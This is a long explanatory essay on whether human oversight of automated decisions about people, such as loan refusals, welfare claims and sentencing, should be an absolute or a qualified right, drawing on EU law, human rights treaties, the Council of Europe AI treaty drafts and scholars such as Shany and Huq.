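# Human oversight of AI decisions: an absolute right or one that depends on context

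## What it would mean for human oversight to be an absolute right

Human oversight of automated decisions means that a person can monitor, approve, change or reverse what an automated system does. Banks, welfare offices, employers and police forces use such systems to make or prepare decisions about people, and lawmakers disagree about how much human involvement to require. Some lawyers and campaigners believe that no one should ever face a serious decision made by a machine alone, and that no government or company should be able to set this right aside. Others would let the requirement vary with the stakes, the kind of decision and whether human involvement improves the result.

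Suppose a woman applies online for a loan of €8,000. The lender's software computes a credit score from her income, debts and payment history, compares it with a cut-off and sends a refusal within seconds. No employee has seen the application. What can she demand?

Under an unconditional ban on machine-only decisions, a fully automated refusal of a loan is unlawful from the start. The applicant can insist that a person with the power to approve her application decide it, and the lender cannot defend the refusal by arguing that she ticked a consent box, that loan officers cost too much or that a statute permits automation. She still has no right to the loan itself, and the loan officer may also refuse her.

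If the ban has exceptions, the applicant first has to find out whether one covers her. Suppose the law permits automated refusals where the applicant has agreed to them, and she did agree. The refusal then stands, and she has only the safeguards attached to that exception. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, provides a right of this kind, with three exceptions.

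Under a rule of human review on request, the software can refuse a loan applicant and the refusal takes effect, but she can then require the lender to assign a person to her case. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit comes close to this. Article 18(8), as reproduced by the legal website Lawplayer, entitles a consumer to human intervention from the creditor, including a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the credit assessment. The right applies whenever the assessment "involves" automated processing, so a lender cannot avoid it by having an employee glance at the score. Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported that member states had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. The rule's weakness is that the applicant has to know about it and use it.

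The last possibility is a duty on the lender to supervise the system as a whole. Trained staff watch the refusal rates, look for errors and can switch the software off. The EU's AI Act takes this approach to systems it classes as high-risk, and Global Relay noted that the proposed Act included credit scoring among them. Such a duty may protect thousands of applicants from a faulty model, but by itself it gives this applicant no right to demand anything about her own file.

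Someone who believes in an absolute right to human oversight thinks the law should apply the unconditional ban, or something very near it, to every serious decision. If she instead thinks oversight should depend on context, she might accept review on request for an €8,000 loan but consider it far too little for a prison sentence.

### Limits, emergencies and waiver

The phrase "non-derogable fundamental right" conflates three questions: whether the law may limit the right in ordinary times, whether a state may suspend it in an emergency, and whether its holder may give it up.

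Most human rights can be limited. Article 52(1) of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights (European Union, 2012) sets the general conditions. A limit must have a basis in law, respect the "essence" of the right, and be necessary and proportionate. It must also genuinely serve a general interest that the Union recognises or the rights of other people. A right that can be limited on such terms is a qualified right.

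Suppose the Charter contained a qualified right to a human decision, and a parliament passed a law letting lenders automate refusals of small loans. A court would have to decide whether cheap, fast credit is a good enough aim, whether a milder measure such as review on request would have achieved it, and whether the law left anything of substance in the right. The law might well survive. A lender that automated its refusals without such a law would fail the first condition, which is that any limit on the right must be provided for by law. If the right were absolute, the court would not weigh the law's aims against it. The Charter can contain absolute rights, because under Article 52(3) a Charter right that corresponds to one in the European Convention on Human Rights keeps the Convention's meaning and scope. The Convention's ban on torture is absolute, so the Charter's general clause on limits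 does not allow courts to balance that ban against other aims.

Suspension is a different matter. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty of 1966, lets a state derogate from some of its obligations, which means suspending them for a time, when an officially proclaimed emergency threatens the life of the nation. The state may go no further than the situation strictly requires. Article 4(2) then puts certain rights out of reach even in such an emergency. The UN Human Rights Committee's *General Comment 29, States of Emergency (article 4)* (2001), written by the experts who monitor the treaty, goes through the list:

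- the right to life
- freedom from torture, cruel treatment and medical experiments without consent
- freedom from slavery and servitude
- freedom from prison for inability to fulfil a contract
- protection against retroactive criminal law
- recognition as a person before the law
- freedom of thought, conscience and religion

Article 15(2) of the European Convention has a shorter list. According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 15 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2023), which the Court's registry prepared and does not bind the judges, the list covers the right to life (except for deaths from lawful acts of war) and the prohibitions of torture, slavery, and punishment without law. Later protocols add the abolition of the death penalty and the rule against trying someone twice for the same offence. Neither treaty's list includes a right to a human decision.

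A right can be on one of these lists without being absolute. Freedom of religion is on the Covenant's list, so no state may suspend it. Yet *Article 18* of the Covenant lets a state restrict the freedom to manifest a religion if the law provides for the restriction and it is necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. A government can therefore close places of worship during an epidemic if it can justify the closure on those grounds, and it needs the same justification in a declared emergency as at any other time. The UN Human Rights Committee concluded from the example of religion that whether a right permits restrictions is independent of whether a state may derogate from it.

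The European list of non-derogable rights omits freedom of religion, so a state may suspend that freedom under the Convention but not under the Covenant. The right to life is on the list, but its built-in exceptions still apply, including one for force that is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence. The ban on torture has no such exceptions and is the standard example of a right that is both absolute and non-derogable.

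Non-derogable status would add very little for the loan applicant, because it matters only in an emergency and her loan was refused in ordinary times. The threshold for an emergency is high. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that terrorism in Northern Ireland met it, but found that Armenia had not shown that post-election demonstrations in Yerevan did. A right to a human decision could be non-derogable and still allow a law that automates most consumer lending. Anyone who wants to rule out such a law needs to ask for an absolute right.

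The UN Human Rights Committee gave two reasons why some rights are on the list of non-derogable rights, which states may not suspend even in an emergency. Some, such as the ban on torture, are there partly because they reflect peremptory norms, the small class of rules from which international law permits no departure. Others, such as freedom of religion and the ban on prison for unpaid contracts, are there because suspending them could never become necessary in an emergency. A general right to a human decision would be hard to justify on the second ground, since a government that had to pay emergency support to millions of households within days could plausibly say that it needed automation. However, the Committee also held that states may not use an emergency to remove the procedural guarantees that protect a listed right, so a trial that may end in a death sentence must always meet the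 full fair-trial standard. By the same logic, a requirement of human judgment could become non-derogable in capital cases while remaining open to suspension in consumer credit.

The remaining question is whether a person can waive the right to human oversight. An applicant who needs money tonight may prefer an answer from software in ten seconds to one from a loan officer on Monday. The discussion so far does not settle whether the law should let her make that choice, because the case law on waiver does not track the other two questions. The European Court of Human Rights' *Waiver of the guarantees of a fair trial* (2025), another registry document, collects the main rulings. A defendant may give up fair-trial guarantees if the waiver is voluntary, informed and unequivocal, has safeguards that match its importance, and does not conflict with an important public interest. Where such safeguards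 were missing, the Court has doubted the value of a signature under a pre-printed "No lawyer sought". This suggests that a tick-box on a loan form may not be enough either, though a criminal suspect facing the police and a customer facing a bank are in different positions.

Other rights are hard to waive. The Court refused to accept that prisoners had waived adequate conditions of detention, because the underlying right is absolute. It took a similar view of the right to liberty, holding that detention may be unlawful even if the detained person agreed to it. The Convention does not list liberty as a non-derogable right, so a state may suspend it in an emergency even though its holder cannot simply waive it.

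In 2007, judges disagreed sharply over waiver in a case about the schooling of Roma children in the Czech Republic. The Grand Chamber held that no one can waive the right not to suffer racial discrimination, according to *D.H. and Others v the Czech Republic* by the European Roma Rights Centre, which brought the application. In *Case of D.H. and Others v. the Czech Republic*, Judge Borrego Borrego called this "particularly disquieting". He objected that the majority had declared Roma parents unable to choose a school for their own children, even assuming they could give informed consent. The same objection applies to any right to a human decision that the holder cannot waive. Such a right would protect people from pressure to consent, but it would also override those who would have consented freely.

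### Where the person stands in the decision

An absolute right to human oversight assumes that people can tell a machine-only decision from a human one. Oversight is usually described as having a human in the loop, where no decision takes effect until a person has acted, or a human on the loop, where the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A third form is human review, where a person reconsiders the decision afterwards.

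Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the loop metaphor with a causal test. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective decision without that person's contribution. Baum and Laux call this role constitutive and compare it to a gate. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They call this role corrective and compare it to a switch. For example, a loan officer is a gate if every refusal waits for the officer's click, and a switch if refusals go out at six o'clock unless the officer stops them. The two set-ups may look identical on the screen, but if the officer goes home early, refusals still go out only in the second.

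The corrective role depends on when the person can act. An officer who can stop a refusal before it takes effect still protects the individual applicant, even if the check happens in an overnight batch. A manager who audits last month's refusals can only improve later decisions. A third kind of overseer sets limits in advance, such as barring the software from refusing anyone whose income records conflict, and revises them based on results. Review at the applicant's request does not fit neatly into any of these types. It is perhaps best understood as a second decision process, started by the applicant's complaint, in which the outcome needs the reviewer's approval.

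Requiring a person to approve every decision guarantees very little oversight. An officer who approves four hundred refusals an hour is in the loop, since nothing goes out without the officer's click, yet oversees nothing. Baum and Laux conclude that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect the applicant better than a perfunctory one in it. They contrast Article 22 of the GDPR, which on its wording seems to require only a human presence in the chain, with Article 14 of the AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee the system. Because their argument is conceptual, it shows that someone in the loop can offer weaker protection than someone on it, but not how often this happens.

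The usual minimum for human involvement to count is the authority, information and time to change the outcome. Authority was missing in 2020, when Ofqual, the exams regulator in England, used an algorithm to standardise school grades and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to alter how the algorithm was applied. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the watchdog for the EU's own institutions, cites this case in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). It warns that simply adding a human does not ensure better outcomes, and it defines "meaningful" oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the decisions.

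That definition is more demanding than it looks. A lender can meet a test of the reviewer's authority, information and time on the day the system goes live, but a test of improvement requires someone to measure results. If loan officers made the software's decisions worse, their involvement would fail the second test while passing the first. People who believe applicants are owed a human decision regardless of its accuracy will prefer the first test.

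### A right for the applicant or a duty on the lender

An individual's right gives a person a claim she can bring before a lender, a regulator or a court, while an operator's duty binds the organisation that builds or runs the system, whether or not anyone complains. Article 14 of the AI Act imposes such a duty. In the wording reproduced by the Council of Europe, designers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights.

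Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together*, point out that academic writing often justifies human oversight as a protection of personal autonomy, but that the Act does not give this as the purpose. A duty that exists to reduce risk serves no purpose where a person reduces no risk, while a right based on autonomy does not depend on the error rate in that way. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi also found gaps in the duty, including a lack of rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

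An applicant's right to human review and a lender's duty to oversee its model also help catch different errors, and a law can include both. Reviewing a refused application can reveal a debt that belongs to someone with the same name, which the lender's overseers may never find because they don't open every file. The overseers can see when the model turns down everyone in a postcode, which an applicant can't know from her own refusal.

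### The main positions

On the strictest view, no machine may make a serious decision about a person on its own, even if a statute allows it, there is an emergency, or the person consents. A less strict view treats human oversight as a qualified right, which parliaments may limit for good reasons if the limits are proportionate. *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill of Human Rights* (Shany, 2025) includes human decision and interaction among the concerns behind such a bill, and a right of that kind could be absolute or qualified.

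Others would accept automated decisions as a starting point and give the affected person a right to an explanation and a human review. A fourth group would make the operator responsible for oversight and require more of it where the risk is higher. This group treats human oversight as one safeguard among several, as does the EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), which describes it as "one important control" within a wider set of governance measures. Finally, sceptics doubt that any legal rule can make human oversight meaningful once automated systems are everywhere.

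## The proposal for a human right to a human decision

Yuval Shany, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued since 2023 that international human rights should include a right to a human decision. The right he proposes would not be absolute.

In *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, Shany (2023) asked whether the arguments for this right follow the same pattern as earlier arguments for new human rights. Supporters of rights that won recognition have offered moral claims, an analysis of the problem that the right would solve, and evidence of broad political support. Shany acknowledges that his method is mostly descriptive. It can show that governments are ready to accept a right, but they could also accept a bad one, so the moral arguments need separate testing.

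Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights*, a summary from the same year, traces the idea from a 1978 French law through European data protection law to other continents. A 2021 Chinese law lets people reject decisions that significantly affect them if software alone made those decisions. An African Union convention with a similar right came into force in 2023. Shany concluded that the right was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right, although he conceded that lawmakers had rarely claimed it had broad international support.

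Support for a human right to a human decision may be weaker than the number of texts endorsing it suggests. *The right to human decision* (2026), a machine-learning conference paper, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right. But it finds three proposals under that name: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out in favour of a human, and a right to exclude machines from certain decisions. A government that supports the first may well oppose the third. Some endorsements also have no legal force. The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights included an opt-out "where appropriate", but it was never binding and the government has since abandoned it.

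### What Shany's right would cover

Shany's 2025 white paper describes the right in the most detail. It would apply to decisions with significant consequences, such as those on immigration status, welfare benefits, jobs, credit and medical treatment, but not to what appears in a social media feed or who gets a special offer. It would also apply to recommendations that people routinely follow, so a lender could not avoid it by calling the software's refusal a recommendation. Shany adds a right to deal with a human in sensitive settings, such as between doctor and patient or teacher and student, even if nobody is making a decision.

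The right would not require a person to make every decision. Effective human oversight or an accessible appeal to someone who can really reconsider the case could satisfy it. The woman who applied for €8,000 might have no complaint under Shany's right if software refused her the loan but she could appeal to a loan officer with the power to approve it.

Much of the proposed right overlaps with existing rights. A welfare claimant can already invoke the rules against discrimination and arbitrary treatment, and the right to an effective remedy. In *Taming the Digital Leviathan* (2020), Langford tested automated decisions against the rights to social security and a fair trial. Shany thinks existing rights do not address the objection to being judged by a machine, which would remain even if the machine were accurate and unbiased. No one has so far understood the ban on inhuman treatment to cover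 this objection, though it might seem to.

Courts could perhaps extend an existing right without a new treaty. Human rights bodies have already read protection from air pollution into the right to privacy in the home. Shany (2025), in *How far can you go*, considers whether the right to privacy could expand in the same way to cover fair and transparent algorithms, and with them a human decision. This would be faster than negotiating a treaty and would avoid the complaint that every new right devalues the old ones. But an interpretation too far from what states agreed to becomes a revision of the treaty, which judges have no power to make.

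Shany calls the right he proposes "relative in nature", meaning qualified rather than absolute. The wording looks deliberate, because the same white paper describes the existing ban on controlling people's thoughts as absolute. Scale, cost and efficiency may justify automation when a state calculates tax or issues parking tickets, especially if people can appeal.

Shany is stricter than the EU about exceptions. Article 22 of the GDPR permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent, and he considers these exceptions too generous for a full human right. He argues that consent should not be enough in criminal cases or in life-and-death medical decisions. It should also carry little weight where an AI decision could cause serious harm, partly because companies can use AI to manipulate people into consenting. In other cases,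 he would respect the choice of someone who clearly prefers a machine, provided there are proper safeguards. People could therefore not waive the right in a few areas, though Shany does not say that a statute could never justify a solely automated decision there.

*Personal Data as a Human Right* (Alvarez-Pallete, Calderón and colleagues, 2026) calls for "categorical red lines" around high-stakes automation that nominal consent cannot remove, with humans keeping the final say or at least a power of review. This is closer to an absolute right on waiver, though it seems to allow a machine to decide first and a person to review the decision afterwards.

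### Dignity

Shany's deepest argument is that leaving a serious decision about a person to software violates her dignity. In his view, software works only with data about her, so letting it decide her case treats her as a mere object, which no one may do.

The first premise has strong support in law. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a statute that allowed the authorities to shoot down a hijacked plane in certain circumstances, because the statute treated people as objects and deprived them of their rights. The second premise is much harder to defend. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, the American legal scholar Aziz Huq (2020) examined the usual grounds for such a right and found that none justified it in general. He argued that "dignity" has too many meanings to settle anything by itself, and that human decisions are often undignified. An overworked official may rank a welfare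 claimant within a minute, air her failings in front of others or take a dislike to her. Some people find software easier to deal with for this reason. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reported that they did not feel judged.

These examples show that officials can humiliate people, but not that software treats people with respect. A claimant could reasonably object to both the rude official and the indifferent program, and ask for a better official.

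In *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction* (2024), Shany bases a version of the argument on rank, so it does not depend on how pleasant the encounter is. Power to decide someone's fate implies a higher rank, so a machine with that power over people ranks above them, at least in the eyes of some. A right to opt out, or to challenge the decision before a person, reaffirms their standing as human beings.

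But the machine probably does not hold the higher rank. A bank that automates its refusals has chosen the software, set the cut-off and kept the power to switch the system off, so the applicant is still subject to the bank. Shany's qualification, "in the eyes of some", also makes the argument depend on what people currently take machine decisions to mean. He accepts that human contact may be close to the core of social life only "at the present transitional phase". Huq suspects that practices which seem dehumanising now will seem ordinary to the next generation.

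Some people think the indignity comes from being judged by statistics about others. Huq replies that human judgment also relies on generalisations, and that software can consider individual evidence. It is also not always wrong to act on statistics about a population, since governments do so when they require seatbelts or vaccinations.

Huq does accept a narrower point, that decisions assigning blame for past acts need evidence about the particular person. He adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue nine-tenths of the time. The owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of the odds, while a friend walking past sees that it is blue. If the screen turned out to be another colour, the owner would merely have been unlucky, but the friend's mistake would need an explanation, perhaps poor eyesight, because only her belief depended on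 the screen's colour at that moment. Similarly, a penalty based on someone's statistical profile would fall on her whatever she had done, so it gives her no reason to obey the law. This is a good reason to keep profiling out of verdicts of guilt, but not to prefer a human who relies on a stereotype to a machine that checks evidence about the person's own conduct. Huq also notes that most official uses of machine learning make predictions and do not assign blame.

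If the dignity argument fully succeeded, it would also apply to minor decisions that few people find objectionable. An automated parking fine uses only data about the driver, yet hardly anyone thinks it degrades her. Shany avoids this problem by limiting his proposed right to significant decisions and allowing exceptions. An absolutist would have to explain why dignity forbids all machine decisions above some level of seriousness and none below it.

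### Being heard, and mercy

Catherine Taylor of Arkansas was denied federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was found only because one conscientious person looked into it. Huq takes the story from the data scientist Cathy O'Neil and treats it as the most powerful case for a right to a human decision. It supports the argument that people often have relevant information about their own case that the system lacks, that only a human can take it in and act on it, and that people are therefore entitled to reach a human before a serious decision becomes final.

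Huq resists this conclusion even for Taylor, because not everyone who appeals will be like her. Some, whom he calls the Elizabeth Taylors, will have been correctly refused but will tell a plausible story. Wealth and education may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case. Huq made the same point in *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* (Psyche, 2021), with the example of wealthy parents who appeal against their children's deservedly low grades and win. Wrongly granted appeals can also harm other people. In welfare, the money could have gone to someone in greater need, and in bail decisions, a dangerous defendant may go free.

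Huq's best evidence comes from criminal sentencing. From 2005 the US Supreme Court gave federal judges more freedom to depart from the sentencing guidelines, which he treats as a very simple algorithm. Differences between judges then rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities. The comparison is imperfect because no one can look up the correct sentence, so wider differences show inconsistency but not necessarily error. Huq admits that disparity alone does not prove an arrangement flawed. The racial disparities are harder to excuse. He also cites studies in which probation officers made predictions less accurate by overriding a risk score.

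None of this is a good reason to refuse Taylor a hearing, because the error in her case was a false record, which a clerk can check without guessing who is sincere. Appeals about facts that documents can settle should produce far fewer bad reversals than appeals to a reviewer's sympathy. Huq would prefer to correct the data for everyone and audit the system regularly. That may well prevent more errors per hour of work, but Taylor needs somewhere to live before the next audit. He answers that a mistake is not in itself a wrong, since criminal courts knowingly tolerate some mistaken convictions, but those courts also allow convicted people to appeal.

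His other objection is more persuasive. Where the law lists the only facts that count, a human adds nothing once the software has those facts right. If a benefit goes to everyone under a certain income, an applicant above it gains nothing by explaining her circumstances to an official. So the argument about being heard supports human involvement mainly where facts are in dispute or the law leaves room for judgment.

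A hearing might also be valuable even if it never changes the result. Huq looks for this idea in the American right to a lawyer and finds that the law mainly protects the defendant's choice of who speaks for her. Personal participation for its own sake has a smaller place in the law than its defenders suppose. He concedes that he cannot fully answer those who believe the state owes each citizen a part in decisions about her, because that is a view about what makes a state legitimate.

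The argument from mercy applies where the applicant has no new facts to offer and the rule fits the case exactly, but the result is still too harsh. An official who can feel compassion may depart from the rule, while a machine that feels nothing cannot show mercy. On this argument, people facing harsh consequences are therefore entitled to a human decision. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary and nobody is entitled to it, which makes it a poor basis for a right.

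A right to ask for mercy does not guarantee mercy. Article 6(4) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives everyone sentenced to death the right to seek a pardon or commutation, but the authorities may refuse. A right to have a person consider an appeal for leniency would work the same way. Its scope would be narrow, because it would help only where the decision-maker may depart from the rule. A judge choosing a sentence usually has some freedom to do so, while a loan officer bound by the bank's lending policy may have none.

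Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue more broadly that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and perhaps never will be, and that relying on what can be counted changes the decision itself. A teacher's grade for effort, for example, no longer measures the same thing once it depends on the number of log-ins. They also admit that humans often review algorithmic output badly. Together, these points support having a person decide from the start more than adding a reviewer at the end, which is cheaper and is what most laws accept.

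### Judges who could themselves be judged

Most of the arguments so far weaken if machines become more accurate, more attentive or better at explaining their decisions. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson tried to find an argument that would hold despite such improvements. They argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to judgment themselves. A juror who votes to convict knows that she could one day be on trial. A machine cannot go to prison or lose its home, so it cannot stand in the defendant's place. They conclude that people should keep the power of judgment even if machines would reach better results.

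The argument is strongest for criminal trials, and its main example is the jury. Elsewhere, the first premise holds for few real institutions. An immigration officer who is a citizen will never face deportation from her own country, and a wealthy banker is unlikely to need a small loan on bad terms. If legitimate judgment required that the roles could be reversed, much human judgment would be illegitimate too. Such officials do share human vulnerability with the people before them and can imagine losing a home. But defending the argument on those grounds weakens it, because it then depends on empathy rather than equal exposure to the decision, and empathy varies a great deal between officials.

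It is also unclear why democratic equality should govern who refuses a loan application, since a private lender does not exercise authority on behalf of citizens. The argument therefore supports a strong rule for criminal trials and perhaps for other coercive acts of the state. Huq thinks the American right to a jury would probably already prevent a machine from deciding the facts about guilt, though he does not accept that current law settles the moral question.

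### Someone to answer for the decision

If a decision harms someone unjustly, somebody should have to explain it and put it right. A machine cannot bear responsibility, so a person must make the decision, or at least take it over before it goes into effect.

Shany's white paper describes how many companies and officials may have helped design, train, sell and use a system, and each can blame another. The victim then struggles to obtain the remedy she is due under human rights law. Huq doubts that machine decisions lack reasons, because people chose what the system should predict and which data to train it on. In his view, the reasons exist but come earlier in the process. He adds that the state often acts without giving reasons, for example when the US Supreme Court declines to hear an appeal.

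Reasons given at the design stage are of limited use to a person who wants to know why a lender refused her a loan. They explain the general policy, while she needs to know which of her debts counted against her and whether it was hers. But she could get that information if lenders had a duty to explain individual decisions, whether or not a human made them.

The conclusion also fails because a court can hold the lender liable for what its software does, just as it can hold an employer liable for what an employee does. Shany himself proposes accountability as a separate right, and suggests strict liability or a reversed burden of proof in some cases. Under strict liability, the injured person would not have to show that anyone was careless. This could help the injured person more than having a junior employee sign off on the decision, who may then be blamed for a system they had no power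 to correct. The accountability argument establishes only that some person or organisation must answer for every serious decision.

### Whether exceptions spread

An absolutist may accept that automated parking fines do no harm and still oppose an exception for them. Once a government automates easy cases, it saves money and lets experienced staff go. Having people decide harder cases then looks expensive by comparison, and fewer people know how to do it. The public also gets used to machine decisions. Each new exception seems small, but together they eventually leave little of the right, so the absolutist considers it safer to allow none.

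Shany would permit automation where people can reasonably expect it, and he says that such expectations may "emerge over time". On that test, the spread of automated decisions would help to justify more of them. Huq points out that automation makes it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so the state may use them more, and that requiring human decisions slows it down. People might welcome that delay when the state is using lethal force but resent it when officials are paying out benefits. Huq also doubts that scattered individuals, each deciding whether to exercise a right, could do much to restrain a powerful state or company.

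However, the argument is a prediction about what legislatures and courts will do, so it needs evidence of what they have done. Freedom of expression has always had exceptions, yet it has survived in many countries. An absolute rule can also weaken without any formal exception. If the law requires a human decision in four million routine cases, clerks will most likely approve them in batches, and lawmakers may then accept this as enough in serious cases too.

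### What surveys can show

Many people say they prefer human decision-makers. In a 2018 survey by the consulting firm Accenture, which Huq cites, a majority of patients preferred seeing a doctor in person to virtual care. But a virtual appointment may also be with a human doctor, so the survey is weak evidence of how patients view machines. Huq also quotes 2018 research by Reuben Binns and colleagues, in which some people thought the very idea of an algorithm making an important decision from past data was unfair.

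In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia report two experiments in which members of the public rated the fairness of legal proceedings led by a human or an AI judge. Participants considered the human judges fairer, but the gap narrowed when the AI held a hearing and when its decision was easier to interpret. People therefore seem to want a human judge partly because they want a chance to speak and a ruling they can follow. A right to a hearing and an explanation might provide both without a human judge.

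Psychologists call reluctance to rely on algorithms "algorithm aversion" and have proposed several causes. People want some control over their lives, they forgive human mistakes more readily than machine mistakes, and they may not know how well the algorithm performs. These causes do not deserve equal weight, because a wish for control is a reason to give people a choice, while not knowing how well a system performs is mainly a reason to publish its record.

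A government can use such findings to judge whether the public will accept automated courts or welfare offices. This is useful because research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler links fair treatment by officials to a greater willingness to obey the law, although later researchers have challenged the evidence. But the findings cannot establish a right, because whether defendants have a right to a human judge does not depend on what most people prefer. The preference for human decisions may also fade. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, a commentary on Huq's article, suggests that the public may in time call for AI to make government decisions.

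### A better machine instead of a human

Huq proposes a right, enforceable in court, to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open what due process, privacy and equality would require in addition. He calls the proposal tentative, and he does not want machines to decide everything. His article concerns high-volume decisions with plenty of past data, such as welfare eligibility, hiring and bail. It excludes questions with a moral element, and therefore much of what courts do.

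That boundary reflects the abilities of the tools Huq was writing about in 2020, which predict an outcome from past cases. Language models can now read an applicant's letter and reply with reasons. A limit based on what machines cannot do will move as they improve, so a permanent limit needs a moral argument, such as the one from role reversal.

A well-calibrated tool can also treat groups unequally. Suppose a lender's software handles 1,000 applicants from each of two districts. In the first, 400 would default on a loan, and in the second 200 would. In both districts the software catches three-quarters of the future defaulters, and three-quarters of the people it refuses would have defaulted. In the first district it refuses 400 people, including 100 of the 600 who would have repaid (about 17 per cent). In the second it refuses 200 people, including 50 of the 800 who would have repaid (about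 6 per cent). Applicants who would repay are therefore almost three times as likely to be refused in the first district. Huq acknowledges that no tool can equalise all the common measures of error at once when groups differ like this. He adds, correctly, that human loan officers face the same problem and may make more mistakes overall. Someone still has to choose which measure matters, and a right to a well-calibrated machine does not determine who that should be.

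In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Jeremias Adams-Prassl (2026) reaches a similar verdict on the existing right in Article 22. He examines its different purposes, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He would protect human agency rather than human decisions as such, through involvement "before, after, and above the loop". For a lender, this could mean consulting borrowers before it adopts the software, giving them a way to contest refusals, and having a body with the power to stop the system. His conclusion is compatible with Huq's but does not require it, because a right can fail through poor drafting or lack of enforcement, and the remedy may then be a better right. Huq argues that even a well-drafted and well-enforced right would lack a sound justification.

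### The applicant who prefers the machine

Suppose officials at a housing office have twice turned away a man whose surname marks him as a member of an unpopular minority, and he has good reason to think they discriminated against him. The city now offers an automated assessment. A rule requiring a human to make every serious decision, though meant to protect his dignity, would send him back to those officials.

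Shany grants that some people prefer AI decisions. If the right only lets people opt out of AI decisions, the man can keep the AI decision by not opting out. A right that he cannot waive would force him to accept a human decision. A defender of such a right could say that the city should discipline its officials and give him an honest one. It should, but he needs a home this month. A better reply is that the software may have learned from those officials' past decisions, in which case it could repeat their discrimination while appearing neutral. This is a strong reason to test the system before offering it, but it does not justify withholding a system that has passed.

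If people can waive the right to a human decision, their consent may mean little. When a city takes a day to decide an application by machine and six months to decide it by a person, few people can wait for the person. The law could require the human route to be comparably fast and cheap. It could also forbid waiver in the areas that Shany singles out, criminal cases and life-and-death medical decisions. A hard case would remain even there, because a defendant may have better grounds than anyone to distrust a human court.

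### The system that makes fewer errors

Suppose officials wrongly refuse 800 of every 10,000 claims for a benefit, and software would wrongly refuse 500. An unconditional right to a human decision would then leave 300 more people without money they are legally owed. The city of Flint, Michigan, made a similar choice in 2018 when, under pressure from residents, it stopped using a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and went back to human judgment, which had a far lower hit rate. Richard Berk and colleagues estimated in 2016 that using an algorithm to guide release decisions could cut repeat offending among defendants in domestic violence cases from 20 to 10 per cent. Huq cites both examples but notes that some researchers doubt whether anyone can predict violence by an individual.

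Someone who insists on an absolute right can accept such consequences, just as people who oppose torture in all circumstances would not permit it even to save lives. But torture is a terrible wrong to its victim, and it is hard to see a comparable wrong in a correct benefit payment that no official has reviewed. The 300 people whom the officials would wrongly refuse also have rights and dignity.

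A defender of human decisions does better to question the figures. An error rate makes sense only where there is a right answer, such as whether a claimant's income was below the limit. It makes much less sense for how long someone deserves to spend in prison. A lower total can also hide a worse distribution, if most of the 500 belong to one group. Software and officials can usually be combined, too. The city could let the software approve claims and have a person examine each proposed refusal, which would reduce errors if reviewers corrected more than they introduced.

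Some legal scholars favor the opposite right, which would let people demand automation where it outperforms humans. Shany's white paper partly supports this idea. The first of the seven rights it lists is access to AI systems, and it suggests that patients may have good reason to insist on treatment that involves AI of higher-than-human quality. One patient's claim to that treatment could conflict with another's claim to a human doctor if a hospital can afford only one of them. A court would then have to weigh the two claims and could not uphold both.

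## The Council of Europe AI treaty: a right to human review drafted and dropped

Between 2022 and 2024, governments negotiated a binding treaty on AI and decided not to include a right to human review. The treaty, known as the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, is meant to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It was drawn up at the Council of Europe, an organisation of 46 states that is separate from the EU and includes the European Court of Human Rights. Eleven other states, including the United States, Canada and Japan, joined the negotiations as observers, according to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024). If support for a human right to a human decision is as broad as Shany believes, one would expect to see it in these negotiations.

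### How the right appeared and disappeared

The international lawyer Daniele Amoroso (2025), in *Is There a Human Oversight Requirement in the AI Framework Convention?*, traces the idea to an expert committee that studied whether a treaty was feasible. In December 2020 the committee listed "sufficient human control and oversight" among the essential principles that existing law did not explicitly guarantee. A year later, in a paper on possible elements of a treaty, it called for "a mandatory right to human review" of public-sector decisions taken or informed by an AI system, as a minimum.

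The chair of a successor committee proposed the first full text, the Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence, Human Rights, Democracy* (2022), on 30 June 2022. Article 7(2) required states to ensure "a right to human review" of decisions that an AI system "substantially informs or takes" and that affect a person's human rights, legal rights or interests. The draft covered private companies as well as public authorities. The woman who was refused €8,000 could probably have relied on this right even if a loan officer had signed the refusal after reading her score, because the score could still have substantially informed the decision.

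The right to human review was qualified from the start. Article 7(5) left the grounds for the right and its exercise to domestic law. Article 8 allowed restrictions that were necessary and proportionate for any of a long list of aims, including national security and "the economic well-being of the country". A government could have cited the economy to restrict the right and keep automated credit cheap.

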